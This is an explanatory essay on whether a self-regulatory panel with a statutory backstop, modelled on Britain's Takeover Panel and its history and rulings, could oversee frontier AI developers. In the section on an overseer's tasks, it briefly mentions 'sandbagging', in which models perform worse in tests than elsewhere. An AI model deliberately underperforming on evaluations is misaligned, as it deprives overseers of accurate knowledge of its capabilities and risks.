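# Practitioner self-regulation with a statutory backstop as a model for overseeing frontier AI

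## What practitioner self-regulation is and what overseeing frontier AI would demand of it

Under practitioner self-regulation, people who work or recently worked in a trade write and apply its rules. A statutory backstop is a set of legal powers for use when the self-regulating body's own authority is not enough or when it fails to act. Britain combines the two in the Panel on Takeovers and Mergers, or Takeover Panel, which has policed company takeovers since 1968, at first without legal powers and now under the Companies Act 2006. Bankers, lawyers and investors fill most of its seats, and its staff give rulings while a bid is still under way. The question is whether a similar panel could oversee the companies that build the most capable AI models.

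Practitioner self-regulation appeals because AI changes faster than legislation and the knowledge needed to oversee it is held by insiders. The best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts. Mark Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that the facts anyone needs to judge a model's risks, such as its training data and safety test results, are either trade secrets or know-how that only insiders have. Government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit those insiders. A panel of practitioners would already know the subject and could in principle change its rules without waiting for a new statute.

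The comparison has a large weakness, though, because takeover rules mostly protect people inside a market. The Takeover Panel's rulebook, *The Takeover Code* (2023), exists mainly to ensure that shareholders in the company being bought are treated fairly and can decide on the bid themselves. According to the Takeover Panel's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024), competition policy, national security and other questions of public interest are matters for government. The Code requires directors who advise on a bid to give their view of its effect on jobs, but the employees get no vote. Many of the potential harms from AI fall on third parties who neither bought the system nor agreed to its use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as a reason why companies may spend too little on preventing them. A panel could serve its own market well for decades without learning to protect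 people outside it.

### From voluntary codes to public agencies

Regulation runs along a spectrum from industry self-regulation to state regulation, and forms along this spectrum differ mainly in who writes the rules and who can punish a firm for breaking them.

A purely voluntary code leaves both to the firms. For example, most of the leading AI developers coordinate their risk management through an association called the Frontier Model Forum, but no law requires them to join and no agency supervises it. A company can drop such voluntary promises whenever it wants. Thomas cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee covering new model releases, arguing that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

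Self-regulation with a statutory backstop leaves rule-writing and daily decisions to the trade, but lets the trade's body call on the law when a firm defies it. The Takeover Panel works this way. One of its committees writes the Code and its staff apply it, while the 2006 Act lets it demand documents, order compensation for certain breaches and ask a court to enforce its rulings. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the government's part as keeping a shotgun "behind the door", loaded and cleaned, and hoping never to use it. He is quoted in an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

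Douglas was describing American stock exchanges, where the government did not just hold its power in reserve. In 1975 Congress expanded the SEC's authority to approve or review the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions, and gave it more power to alter the rules itself. The result is supervised self-regulation, in which an industry body still drafts and enforces rules but a public agency routinely checks them. The main American case is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body under the SEC that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, all of which must belong to it to trade. The Takeover Panel's rule-making committee, by contrast, consults on amendments and then issues them on its own responsibility. Several American proposals for AI copy FINRA, including a standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to set up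 themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

Under direct regulation, a public agency sets the rules, inspects firms and punishes violations. Thomas calls the European Union's AI Act the most ambitious attempt at this for AI, although private bodies made up mostly of industry participants write its technical standards. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants a purer form of direct regulation for the United States, in which accredited outside evaluators might help examine developers but the government "alone imposes every binding consequence".

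A public agency may not have to be slow or ill-informed, though supporters of self-regulation tend to suggest that it does. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that with roughly five frontier laboratories to examine, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency everything he wants for a self-regulatory body, including industry funding, quicker rule-making and the roughly $1 million a year he thinks a good AI engineer costs. He objects that Congress has never done so, but this objection is about American politics and need not hold in other countries.

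### How a takeover works

In a takeover, a bidder (the "offeror" in the Code) offers to buy all or most of the shares in a target company (the "offeree"). The target's shareholders decide the outcome, and in the simplest kind of bid each chooses whether to sell. The target's directors advise them. A bid is usually called "recommended" if the directors support it and "hostile" if they publicly advise shareholders to reject it; the legal directory Legal 500 uses "hostile" in this sense. Directors who expect to lose their posts have a motive to obstruct a bid, so the Code forbids directors to frustrate an offer without the shareholders' consent.

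Bids then move quickly, on a timetable set out in Slaughter and May's *A Guide to Takeovers in the United Kingdom* (2026). In a hostile bid, the target's board ordinarily hears of the offer only a few minutes before the public does. The bidder normally has 28 days from its announcement to send shareholders the formal offer document. If any condition is still outstanding at midnight on the sixtieth day after the document is sent, the bid lapses unless the Panel agrees to suspend or extend the timetable. The parties may not even control when the bid is announced, because once a bidder has approached the board, a five per cent rise in the target's share price in one day can force a public announcement.

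During a bid, the shares keep trading at prices that depend on whether investors think it will succeed. Suppose the two sides disagree about whether the bidder may buy another large block of shares this afternoon. A ruling next month would be of little use, because by then thousands of shareholders may have sold at a price that the ruling would have changed. Delay also helps whichever side is losing. The Takeover Panel says it wants flexibility and speed partly because tactical litigation can take the decision away from shareholders.

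The Competition and Markets Authority, the public agency that examines whether mergers harm competition, has 40 working days for the first stage of its review alone. The difference in speed proves less than it seems to, because forecasting whether a merger will weaken competition is harder than most of the questions a takeover regulator has to answer in an afternoon.

The most important number in the Code is 30 per cent, the share of a company's votes at which a shareholder is treated as having control. This is less than a majority, but it is often enough to decide votes when the other shares are spread among many small investors, some of whom never vote. Suppose a buyer pays a founding family £3 a share for a 30 per cent stake. Without a rule, only the family would be paid for control, while the other shareholders would be left in a company controlled by someone new. Rule 9 of the Code therefore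 requires the buyer to make a mandatory offer, which is a bid for all the remaining shares, with payment available in cash, at no less than the highest price the buyer paid in the previous twelve months. In this example, the buyer would have to offer the other shareholders at least £3 a share.

The rule also applies to people who act together. At MWB Group, a British company, senior managers and their associates held about 29.7 per cent between them. In January 2010 they secretly acquired interests in enough further shares to take them past 50 per cent, and made no offer.

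### Which companies are frontier developers

A panel for AI would need its own rule for deciding whom it governs. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. That definition is good enough for discussion, but a statute needs a criterion that officials can measure.

Thomas would begin with any organisation that maintains a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Only a handful of models had reached that figure when he wrote in July 2026. The amount of arithmetic used in training is a poor proxy for danger, and a worse one than votes are for control. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Earlier advances had come largely from bigger training runs, but OpenAI trained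 o1 to reason through a question before answering, and the model did better the more computing time it had for each answer. Its small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold that a Californian bill had proposed that year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would define which companies are covered rather than which models, for instance by a company's annual spending on AI research or on computing. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. Thomas also regards the operation count as a stopgap until a test of capability can replace it. He would let a government supervisor make any changes to the threshold, because it determines who bears the costs and who votes on the rules, and established companies would have an interest in setting it to their own advantage.

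On any of these definitions the group is tiny, unlike the group of bidders in takeovers. Bidders announced 61 firm offers under the Code in the year to March 2024, and many bidders will never need the Panel's goodwill again. An AI panel would face the same few companies year after year. It would know them well, but each would be very rich and a likely next employer for the panel's staff.

### What an overseer has to do

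Any overseer of frontier AI, whether a panel, a self-regulatory body like FINRA, or a ministry, has five tasks. It must set standards, find out what is happening inside the company, decide cases before harm occurs, enforce its decisions, and answer to the public.

Without common standards, each developer judges its own work, but it is hard to know what those standards should require. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy observe in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Models outgrow the standard tests, and a certificate may mean little once the system changes. Models can also perform worse in tests than they do elsewhere, a behaviour that researchers have observed in experiments and call sandbagging. The Takeover Code grew out of what the Takeover Panel describes as the "collective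 opinion of those professionally involved" about fair dealing, and those professionals had seen a good deal of unfair dealing. AI practitioners have far fewer cases to generalise from, and the worst cases they worry about have not happened.

An overseer needs to see inside the company because little is visible from outside. Developers keep to themselves much of what they know about the data they used, what went wrong during training and how their models did on internal tests. They also run systems in-house that are more capable than the ones they sell, so an inspector who looked only at released products would always be behind. In July 2026 Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote that companies grant outside access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time.

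The takeover precedent looks both most useful and most strained on timing. After establishing the breach at MWB Group, the Panel ordered three former managers to compensate shareholders at 40 pence a share, some fourteen years after the event. The remedy was late but sensible, because the shareholders had lost money. No payment would make good a biological attack that an AI model had helped someone to carry out. Thomas concludes that rules for frontier AI have to take effect before a model reaches the public. To enforce such rules, a panel would need the power to delay a release as well as the ability to act quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised one proposed American framework under which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if the evaluators miss their deadline.

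A self-regulatory body must be able to enforce its decisions against companies that would gain by ignoring them. If compliance is voluntary, a developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. The law could bind every developer by requiring a certificate to release a model, but the Cato Institute article notes that the body issuing certificates could then decide whether a company got any return on billions of dollars of investment.

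Power on that scale is why an overseer has to answer to the public, through officials whom voters can remove, fair procedures and review by the courts. Each of these takes time, and self-regulation was largely meant to save time. The public may also care about different things than the experts do. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that people would trust a body that tested only for what companies and security agencies fear and did not examine jobs, privacy and inequality. The Takeover Panel can decline to consider the public interest because ministers and other regulators consider it. A panel for AI could be as narrow only if someone else covered what it left out.

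## Why the City of London created the Takeover Panel, who runs it and whom it serves

The Takeover Panel's narrow concern with shareholders dates from the 1950s, before the Panel existed. Financiers had begun buying British companies against the wishes of the directors, and nobody had settled whether directors or shareholders should decide if a bid succeeded. The bankers and brokers of the City of London, the capital's financial district, wrote rules on the question largely because they feared that Parliament would otherwise do so.

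### The bid battles of the 1950s

Hostile bids paid well in post-war Britain because many companies' shares were cheap relative to the companies' assets. Inflation had pushed up the value of land and buildings, but investors judged shares mainly by their dividends, which government restrictions held down. *Who Writes the Rules for Hostile Takeovers, and Why?* (Armour and Skeel, 2006) describes the first successful hostile bid, the financier Charles Clore's early 1953 offer for J. Sears, a shoe retailer whose city-centre shops were worth far more than its accounts showed. Clore made his offer directly to the shareholders, and a large majority sold to him even though the board promised them bigger dividends. According to *The Dawn of Shareholder Value*, a history of these early bids, the government publicly condemned "speculative" offers but privately accepted them.

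Directors soon found ways to deny shareholders the choice. Later in 1953 another financier, Harold Samuel, began buying shares in the Savoy Hotel company, intending to turn its Berkeley Hotel into offices. The directors sold the Berkeley to a new company, leased it back on terms that required it to remain a hotel, and gave the new company's voting shares to the trustees of the Savoy's pension fund. Samuel could then no longer convert the Berkeley even if he won control of the Savoy. A barrister who investigated for the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for company law, concluded that the directors had gone too far. But his report was not legally binding, and another leading barrister had advised the directors that the scheme was lawful.

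The fight for British Aluminium in 1958 split the City. The company's directors rejected a bid from a partnership of the American firm Reynolds Metal and Britain's Tube Investments. Without telling their shareholders, they agreed to issue new shares amounting to a one-third stake to a rival, Alcoa. When the partnership took its offer to the shareholders, fourteen City institutions backed the directors, led by two of the oldest merchant banks (the investment banks of their day). They offered to buy half of any investor's shares if the investor kept the other half until the hostile bid lapsed. The insurers, pension funds and other institutional investors sold to the hostile bidder anyway, leaving the fourteen as minority shareholders in a company that their opponents controlled.

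In July 1959 the Governor of the Bank of England, the state-owned central bank, secretly asked the trade bodies of the merchant banks, large commercial banks and institutional investors to draw up a code of conduct with the Stock Exchange. Armour and Skeel think he acted at least partly out of fear of legislation. The resulting code, the *Notes on Amalgamation of British Businesses*, appeared that autumn. Under the Notes, nobody was to interfere with the free market in shares, and each shareholder was to decide for himself whether to sell, with enough information and time to do so sensibly. But there was no penalty for ignoring the Notes, and they named no one to settle disputes.

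### The Panel's founding and its first crisis

The Notes broke down in 1967, when Aberdare and Thorn fought for control of Metal Industries. Aberdare gained control by buying a block of shares that a third party had collected in the market. The Metal Industries board then took control away by issuing new shares to Thorn, the device that had caused such anger at British Aluminium. *The Economist* called the Notes "a dead letter", and the financial press wanted a British version of the American SEC. The Prime Minister, Harold Wilson, said statutory rules were not the answer. Within days the Bank of England's working party was meeting again.

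By the end of March 1968 the working party had produced the first Takeover Code, with ten general principles and thirty-five rules. Many of the rules were meant to stop recent tricks, such as directors issuing shares or selling important assets during a bid without the shareholders' approval. The Panel opened on 27 March to apply the Code, with nine part-time members from the organisations behind the working party. It handled 575 cases in its first year.

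The Panel's authority nearly collapsed within four months. In July 1968 two American companies, Philip Morris and American Tobacco, were competing to buy Gallaher, Britain's second-largest tobacco company. American Tobacco offered 35 shillings (£1.75) a share, but only for about half of each investor's holding. Its London advisers, the merchant bank Morgan Grenfell and the stockbroker Cazenove, also bought some £20 million of shares for it on the market from City institutions in two hours. The Spectator (1968) explained that this was unfair because the institutions got the full price for everything they sold, while a small shareholder who relied on the formal offer could sell only half his shares at 35 shillings and had to take a much lower market price for the rest.

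The Panel ruled that the two firms had broken the Code. They replied publicly that they had complied with it "in every respect". Fildes (1968), in *City Diary*, could find nobody in the City who agreed with them, but it was less clear who would act against them, because the Panel had no penalties of its own and each trade disciplined its own members. The Stock Exchange's council agreed that Cazenove had breached the Code, but excused it because the Code was obscure. The Spectator reported in August that the merchant banks' committee had considered Morgan Grenfell's case three times without reaching agreement, because a censure would have implied that the Stock Exchange had been wrong to excuse Cazenove. By November the merchant banks had censured Morgan Grenfell and it had apologised, but American Tobacco kept Gallaher.

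Time's *Britain Fast Burn* reports that the Panel withdrew its finding under pressure. That is hard to reconcile with the Governor of the Bank of England's open letter to the merchant banks on 15 August, which called the Panel's published rulings "entirely justified" (Bank of England, *Take-overs and mergers*, 1968). The Governor also asked the banks to suggest "effective sanctions against wilful infringements". He warned that if the present arrangements proved inadequate, "no doubt some form of statutory control will be considered", and that it would be more onerous for everyone. Ministers had already made this threat plausible. In July, Anthony Crosland, who ran the Board of Trade, told Parliament that he would not hold an inquiry into Gallaher but would consider the issues when preparing a new companies bill (Hansard, 1968). After more disputed bids that year, the government made clear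 that it would have to legislate unless the Panel reformed quickly.

The Panel that emerged in 1969 was a different sort of body, with a full-time staff paid for by City institutions and led by Ian Fraser, a takeover specialist from the merchant bank S.G. Warburg. Lord Shawcross, a former Attorney-General, became chairman, and a retired judge from Britain's highest court headed a new appeal committee. Most importantly, the trade associations agreed to punish their own members, up to expulsion, at the Panel's request. The Stock Exchange told its member firms to obey the Code "both in letter and in spirit", in a notice that survives as the Takeover Panel's *The City Code on Take-overs and Mergers* (1969).

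A scandal that summer helped the new regime. Leasco, an American company, was buying Pergamon Press, a publisher in which Robert Maxwell held 31 per cent, when doubts arose about Pergamon's accounts. The Panel insisted on full disclosure and asked the Board of Trade to investigate Pergamon. The Panel's firmness largely silenced calls for a British SEC, even though it had relied on a government department to investigate.

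### Why firms obeyed a body without legal powers

Armour and Skeel call the outcome "coerced self-regulation". The term fits the events of 1959, 1967 and 1968, when the City acted each time under threat of legislation. That threat explains why the City as a whole wanted rules, but an individual bank could still hope to break them while everyone else followed them.

Part of the explanation is that the same banks, brokers and investors met on one deal after another within a single square mile. Armour and Skeel cite a standard result in game theory that people who expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely can sustain cooperation that would not be worthwhile in a single encounter, because anyone who cheats can expect retaliation. The Gallaher case suggests that this was not enough. Cazenove and Morgan Grenfell were leading City firms, yet they defied the Panel, apparently judging that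 they could survive the bad feeling. From 1969 a firm that defied the Panel could lose its membership of the Stock Exchange or its trade association, and with it much of its business.

The threat of exclusion also gave the Panel power over bidders who did not care about their reputation in London. American Tobacco, a foreign company, might never make another British bid. But it needed a London broker to buy shares on the London market, so a rule that bound brokers would restrain it too. The Panel warned in a later edition of the Code that people who ignored its rules might lose the use of Britain's securities markets.

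Kershaw (2015), in *Corporate Law and Self-Regulation*, describes the City's choice as a comparison of costs. Firms have reason to regulate themselves when the cost of doing so, including the effort of agreeing on rules and keeping to them, is lower than the cost to them of state regulation, after allowing for the chance that the state will really act. As a simplified example, suppose that self-regulation would cost a bank £1 million a year and would prevent a law costing it £3 million. If the bank puts the chance of such a law at one in two, doing nothing has an expected cost of £1.5 million, so self-regulation is cheaper. At one in ten, the expected cost falls to £300,000, so the bank will do nothing.

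Self-regulation may suit some firms and not others because its costs differ between them. Kershaw argues that reluctant firms will stay out unless the keener ones have more influence or someone coordinates them all. The Bank of England coordinated firms in the City. It had close links with both ministers and the banks, and by 1968 its Governor had staked his own authority on the Panel.

Kershaw treats this calculation as secondary to politics, because firms can regulate themselves only if the state lets them. British governments of the period expected a trade to fix its own problems and intervened only when a problem had become a crisis. In the United States, by contrast, Congress had barred the New York Stock Exchange in the 1930s from regulating many of the matters that the City later handled privately. Armour and Skeel conclude that Wall Street could never have created a Panel of its own.

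### Who runs the Panel and who pays for it

The modern Panel has a Chair, Deputy Chairs and up to thirty other members. Financial and business bodies appoint ten of them, including one each from the Investment Association, the Association of British Insurers and the Confederation of British Industry, and two from the banking association UK Finance. The Panel appoints everyone else on the advice of its own nomination committee, so ministers appoint no one.

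Each member sits on either the Code Committee, which writes the rules, or the Hearings Committee, which reviews the staff's rulings. Nobody who has served on the Code Committee may join the Hearings Committee. In September 2024 the Hearings Committee included merger bankers from Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Numis, several company chairs, and Lord Monks, a former head of the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British trade unions. The Code Committee's eleven members were mostly lawyers, fund managers and company directors, and none came from a union.

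The full-time staff, known as the Panel Executive, do the daily work. Their Director General is usually an investment banker on secondment, lent by his bank for a fixed period. Ian Hart came from UBS and returned there, and Omar Faruqui of Barclays succeeded him in May 2024. Derek Shakespeare, the chairman of Deutsche Bank's mergers business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, took over on 1 August 2026 for a two-year term, which the Takeover Panel (2026) had announced in May. In September 2024, six of the 26 people on the staff list were secondees, including four case officers from Deutsche Bank, Citigroup and two law firms.

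Secondment keeps the Panel up to date, since its head has recently been running bids himself. It also puts him in an awkward position, because for two years the Panel will oversee bids by clients of Deutsche Bank, which expects him back. The permanent staff are some protection, because they include most of the senior people below the Director General and are not due to return to a bank. But permanent staff can also come from banks. In March 2026 the Panel appointed Sian Evans, Citigroup's head of UK mergers, as a Deputy Director General.

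The market funds the Takeover Panel through charges on the documents that parties publish during a bid and a levy on share trades worth more than £10,000. Stockbrokers must collect the levy from their customers wherever the trade takes place (London Stock Exchange, *Panel on Takeovers and Mergers*, 2026). The levy was 100p a trade from 2002 until December 2024, when the Panel raised it to 150p. Income in 2023-24 was £11.9 million, down from £15.3 million three years earlier. Ordinary spending was £14.0 million and the MWB Group case cost another £4.9 million, so the Panel drew on its reserves, which still held £27.6 million at the end of the year.

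A regulator funded this way earns more when there are more bids, so it has a mild interest in keeping takeovers common. But the levy spreads the cost over so many investors that no company can pressure the Panel by refusing to pay. An AI panel that relied on fees from five or ten developers would be much more exposed to such pressure.

### Whether practitioners captured the rules

A regulator is captured when it serves the firms it regulates instead of the people it should protect, and a Panel of bankers who go back to their banks is obviously at risk. In *Marriage guidance*, a 2005 interview with Richard Murley, then the Panel's Director General, Power noted how easily outsiders dismissed the Panel as a relic of the City's "old boys' network". Murley himself had studied at Oxford, trained at a leading law firm and a merchant bank, and was on loan from Goldman Sachs. Power thought the outsiders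 were wrong because the practitioners who dealt with the Panel respected it so much. That respect is weak evidence against capture, since a captured regulator would also be popular with the people who had captured it.

The rules themselves are a better guide to whom the Panel serves, and the managers of large companies plainly did not write the ban on frustrating bids. Directors in the United States have much more freedom to resist a bid. In 1985 the highest court in Delaware, where about half of the largest American companies were incorporated, accepted the "poison pill", a defence that can stop a hostile bidder.

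Armour and Skeel explain the difference by who helped write the rules. For decades after the war, the British tax system pushed savings into institutions by taxing individuals' investment income at a top rate of around 90 per cent while leaving pension funds' dividends untaxed. An institution with small stakes in hundreds of companies had little reason to monitor any one of them, because it could sell its shares. It could not sell out of the whole market, though, so it had good reason to press for rules that applied to every company. Institutional investors took part in drafting the Notes and the Code at every stage, and company managers were poorly organised. English judges, who made takeover law before the Code, had been friendly to managers too. This supports the view that the choice of rule-maker affected the content of the rules.

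Kershaw credits the merchant banks instead. In a book chapter (abstract on ScienceGate), he challenges the idea that institutional shareholders produced the Code to protect themselves. He argues that the merchant banks took control of the rules once they realised how much money they could make from an active market in hostile takeovers. The ban keeps bids alive and each bid earns bankers fees, so the bankers who have to follow the Code have good reason to uphold it. Kershaw calls this "bribing the quarterback" and believes it is a large part of why the Panel works so well.

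The two accounts are hard to separate, because investors and bankers both gained from a ban on blocking bids. Gallaher fits neither especially well. The City institutions were the sellers who got the full price that morning, and a leading merchant bank had arranged the purchase, but the Panel ruled against the bank to protect the small shareholders who had missed out. The Panel protected small shareholders again after an investor named David Rowland bought control of Venesta in the market in 1971 without making an offer to the other shareholders. In January 1972 it introduced the first version of the mandatory offer, with a threshold of 40 per cent, which it cut to 30 per cent in 1974.

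Small shareholders had little say in the Panel, but Shawcross had a political reason to look after them. He believed that one more scandal might bring legislation, particularly under a Labour government, and he wanted rules that would prevent it. The threat of legislation therefore affected the content of the rules as well as whether firms obeyed them. This threat helped small shareholders because their complaints could end the Panel's independence.

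Takeovers were also easy for outsiders to watch. Kershaw points out that rival bidders and angry directors expose each other's tactics, so the public can generally see what is going on. He argues that self-regulation offers more but is also more open to abuse where insiders know much more than everyone else. Their expertise is then worth more, and it is harder for anyone to notice when they bend the rules in their own favour. By that reasoning, frontier AI would benefit more than takeovers did from practitioners' knowledge and would be at greater risk of capture.

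### Kraft, Cadbury and the people without a vote

Even if the Panel treats all shareholders fairly, it may still neglect everyone else. Critics made this complaint in early 2010, when the American food company Kraft bought Cadbury, the British chocolate maker, for about £11.5 billion. During the bid, Kraft had said that it expected to keep open a factory at Somerdale, near Bristol, which Cadbury had planned to close. Within days of winning control, Kraft announced that it would close the factory after all. The Panel publicly criticised Kraft for the original statement but could not save the jobs. Critics also objected that investors who had bought Cadbury shares only after the bid became public, hoping for a quick profit, had helped to decide the company's future.

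The Panel reviewed its rules in response to the public argument over Cadbury, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2010) noted. The consultation drew 97 formal responses, some from trade unions, a number that the Takeover Panel's *Review of Certain Aspects of the Regulation of Takeover Bids* (2010) calls unprecedented. Some commentators wanted bids to need the support of 67 or 75 per cent of the shares, or to take the vote away from anyone who had bought after the bid began, but the Panel adopted neither proposal. City AM's *Takeover panel review is wise and thoughtful* opposed both on the ground that long-term and short-term shareholders alike want a good financial return and deserve equal treatment.

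The changes the Panel did make took effect in September 2011, about nineteen months after Kraft's purchase. A possible bidder now had 28 days from being publicly named to make a firm offer or walk away, unless the target agreed to more time. The Panel also banned most agreements under which a target promised the bidder a fee if the deal fell through. Both changes strengthened the position of the target's directors. For employees, the Panel required bidders to disclose more about their plans for jobs and sites, and normally to stand by those plans for a year. It also made target companies pay to publish their employee representatives' opinion of the bid.

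Workers gained information and a chance to be heard, but no power over the result, and even the information was sometimes thin. In May 2024 the Panel's staff had to remind bidders that they did not disclose enough by saying they would carry out a strategic review after the purchase. People with no connection to either company have even less standing. In 2023-24 the Takeover Panel dealt with a complaint from a man who had campaigned in open letters against an offer for the property website OnTheMarket. The Chair found no breach of the Code and ruled that the man had no right to a hearing, because he owned no shares in either company and the deal would not directly affect him.

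## How the Panel writes its rules and gives rulings during a bid

The Panel Executive answers most questions about a bid without a hearing, often before anyone has had a chance to break a rule. A party that disagrees with the answer can ask the Hearings Committee to review it, and can then appeal to the Takeover Appeal Board, an independent tribunal.

### From a telephone call to an appeal

Suppose a bidder holds 24 per cent of a target's votes, and its bank has found someone willing to sell another 4 per cent this afternoon. A fund run by a former director of the bidder holds 3 per cent. If the fund is independent, the purchase takes the bidder to 28 per cent, below the threshold for a mandatory offer. But if the bidder and the fund have a formal or informal understanding to cooperate in gaining control, they are "acting in concert". The purchase would then take their combined holding to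 31 per cent, and the bidder would have to make a mandatory offer.

The Takeover Panel requires anyone, including the bank, who is "in any doubt whatsoever" about whether a plan complies with the Code to consult the Executive first, and it does not accept legal advice as an alternative. Failing to consult can itself be a breach. In the MWB Group case, the Panel publicly censured a former joint finance director for not consulting it.

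The bank can telephone for guidance without naming the companies, but it cannot rely on the answer. To get a ruling, it must name them and disclose everything relevant it knows. The Executive may give an unconditional ruling if it can also hear the target's side. If it cannot, perhaps because the target does not yet know of the plan, it may give a conditional ruling based only on the bank's account and change it after hearing from the others. Either kind of ruling binds everyone who has been told of it.

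The target, or anyone else the ruling affects who has a sufficient interest in the matter, can ask the Hearings Committee for a review. The Executive sets the deadline for asking, from a few hours to a month. The committee needs a quorum of five and can meet at whatever notice its chair thinks right. The Executive's ruling stays in force in the meantime unless the committee or its chair directs otherwise, so if the ruling favoured the bidder, the bidder could buy the shares that afternoon unless the target obtained such a direction. The Executive can also pass an unusually difficult question to the committee without ruling on it.

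Any party to the committee's proceedings can appeal to the Takeover Appeal Board. The committee's ruling binds the parties unless the Board overturns it. The Master of the Rolls, who heads the civil courts of England and Wales, appoints the Board's chair and deputy chairs, who have usually been senior judges.

### Principles, waivers and the spirit of the Code

The Code has 38 rules, which are based on six General Principles. A bidder must treat all holders of the same class of share equivalently, and the other shareholders must be protected if someone acquires control. Shareholders need enough time and information to decide, and the target's directors must not take the decision away from them. Nobody may create a false market in the shares. Before announcing a bid, a bidder must make sure it can pay, and the bid must not disrupt the target's business for longer than is reasonable.

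The Panel applies the principles and rules according to their spirit as well as their letter, so a scheme that the wording permits may still break the Code. The Panel can also waive a rule that would be too harsh or inappropriate in a particular case, if it respects the General Principles and gives reasons. In 2022 it proposed giving itself more freedom to waive rules in exceptional circumstances, such as the rescue of a company in serious financial trouble, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Takeover Panel consultations on competitive situations and miscellaneous Takeover Code changes* (2022). In 2023 it adopted that set of amendments broadly as proposed.

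Most waivers are more routine. An investor with 29 of a company's 100 shares has 29 per cent of the votes. If the company buys back and cancels five shares belonging to other people, the same 29 shares carry 30.5 per cent. The investor may then have to make a mandatory offer to the other shareholders without having bought anything. The Executive can waive this obligation, normally after the other shareholders have voted to approve the waiver. In 2023-24 it granted 47 such waivers for share issues and buybacks. It also exempted nine offers or proposals from the Code altogether because the companies had very few shareholders.

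The OnTheMarket complaint concerned the principle of equivalent treatment. CoStar, the bidder, offered every shareholder 110 pence a share. Some shareholders were estate agents with special fee arrangements, which OnTheMarket had given them in return for listing properties on its website. The complainant argued that CoStar's offer should have taken those arrangements into account. The chair of the Hearings Committee held that the arrangements were personal to the agents and did not attach to their shares, so offering the same price for every share was equivalent treatment.

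### The Third Point case

A dispute in 2025 further strained the idea of following the Code's spirit. Third Point, an American investment firm, managed Third Point Investors Limited (TPIL), an investment company listed in London. According to *Takeover Panel Hearings Committee Chair Rejects Appeal Against Panel Executive Ruling* (2025), by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the law firm that advised TPIL, a series of transactions would leave Third Point and its associates with 26.2 per cent of the votes but 43.7 per cent of the economic interest.

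The gap existed because about two-fifths of TPIL's shares carried votes but no right to any of its money. A separate company held these "B shares" and had to vote them in the interests of the shareholders as a whole. Without the B shares, Third Point's group would have had 43.7 per cent of the votes as well, above the 30 per cent threshold. A group of investors asked the Executive to disregard the B shares and require a mandatory offer.

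The Executive refused on 13 August 2025. Rule 9 counts all votes shareholders can currently cast at a general meeting, and the B shares carried votes. TPIL was also about to move from Guernsey to the Cayman Islands, so the Code would no longer cover it by the time Third Point acquired the extra shares. The chair of the Hearings Committee called the ruling plainly correct and rejected the request for a review as having no reasonable prospect of success.

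In its *Response to the Takeover Panel Hearings Committee ruling* (2025), the TPIL Investor Group complained that the Panel had taken a "narrow rules-based approach" when the spirit of the Code was to protect shareholders on a change of control. Their complaint had some merit, since a company could apparently escape the Code by moving abroad between proposing a transaction and completing it. But the B shares dated from TPIL's flotation, so nobody had created them to avoid this offer, and other investment funds have similar arrangements. The 30 per cent threshold is useful because a buyer can work out in advance whether he is above or below it. If the Panel had disregarded votes that plainly existed, later buyers could not have relied on that calculation.

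The Panel read Rule 9 much as a court might have, but its procedure was very different. The Executive ruled a day before TPIL's shareholders voted on the transactions, and before Third Point had acquired the shares in dispute. When the investors requested a review of that ruling, the Executive argued that it would be hopeless, and the chair agreed without convening the committee. *Takeover Panel rules Third Point not obliged to make mandatory offer* (2025) dates the chair's decision to 1 September, nineteen days after the original ruling. Courts can also act urgently, such as by granting a temporary injunction after hearing only one side. But a company cannot telephone a judge to ask whether its plan is lawful, and a judge cannot excuse it from a statute because the result would be harsh.

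### How many rulings there are, and how fast they come

The Executive probably makes hundreds of rulings a year, and parties formally contest very few of them, according to the takeover lawyer Selina Sagayam in *Learnings from Some Recent Contested Cases Before the UK Takeover Panel*. There are fewer bids than rulings. There were 61 firm offers in 2023-24 and 57 in 2024-25, twelve of the latter worth more than £1 billion, according to Hamilton (2025) in *The Takeover Panel 2024 / 2025 Annual Report and Accounts are published*. White & Case's *UK Public M&A market update* (2026) counted 41 in the first eight months of 2026. The Executive also deals with many possible bids that never become public.

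Only two matters came before the Hearings Committee in 2023-24, the MWB Group case and the OnTheMarket complaint, and its chair dismissed the complaint without convening the committee. In 2024-25 the committee held no hearings. Sagayam credits this record to early consultation, the Panel's preference for agreement and the quality of the Executive's reasoning. But banks may also avoid disputes with the Executive because they expect to need its help on their next deal. Another possible reason is that most bids are friendly, so both companies want the deal to go through and have little to gain from a dispute. The target's board was still withholding its recommendation at the end of only four of the 60 bids that concluded in 2023-24.

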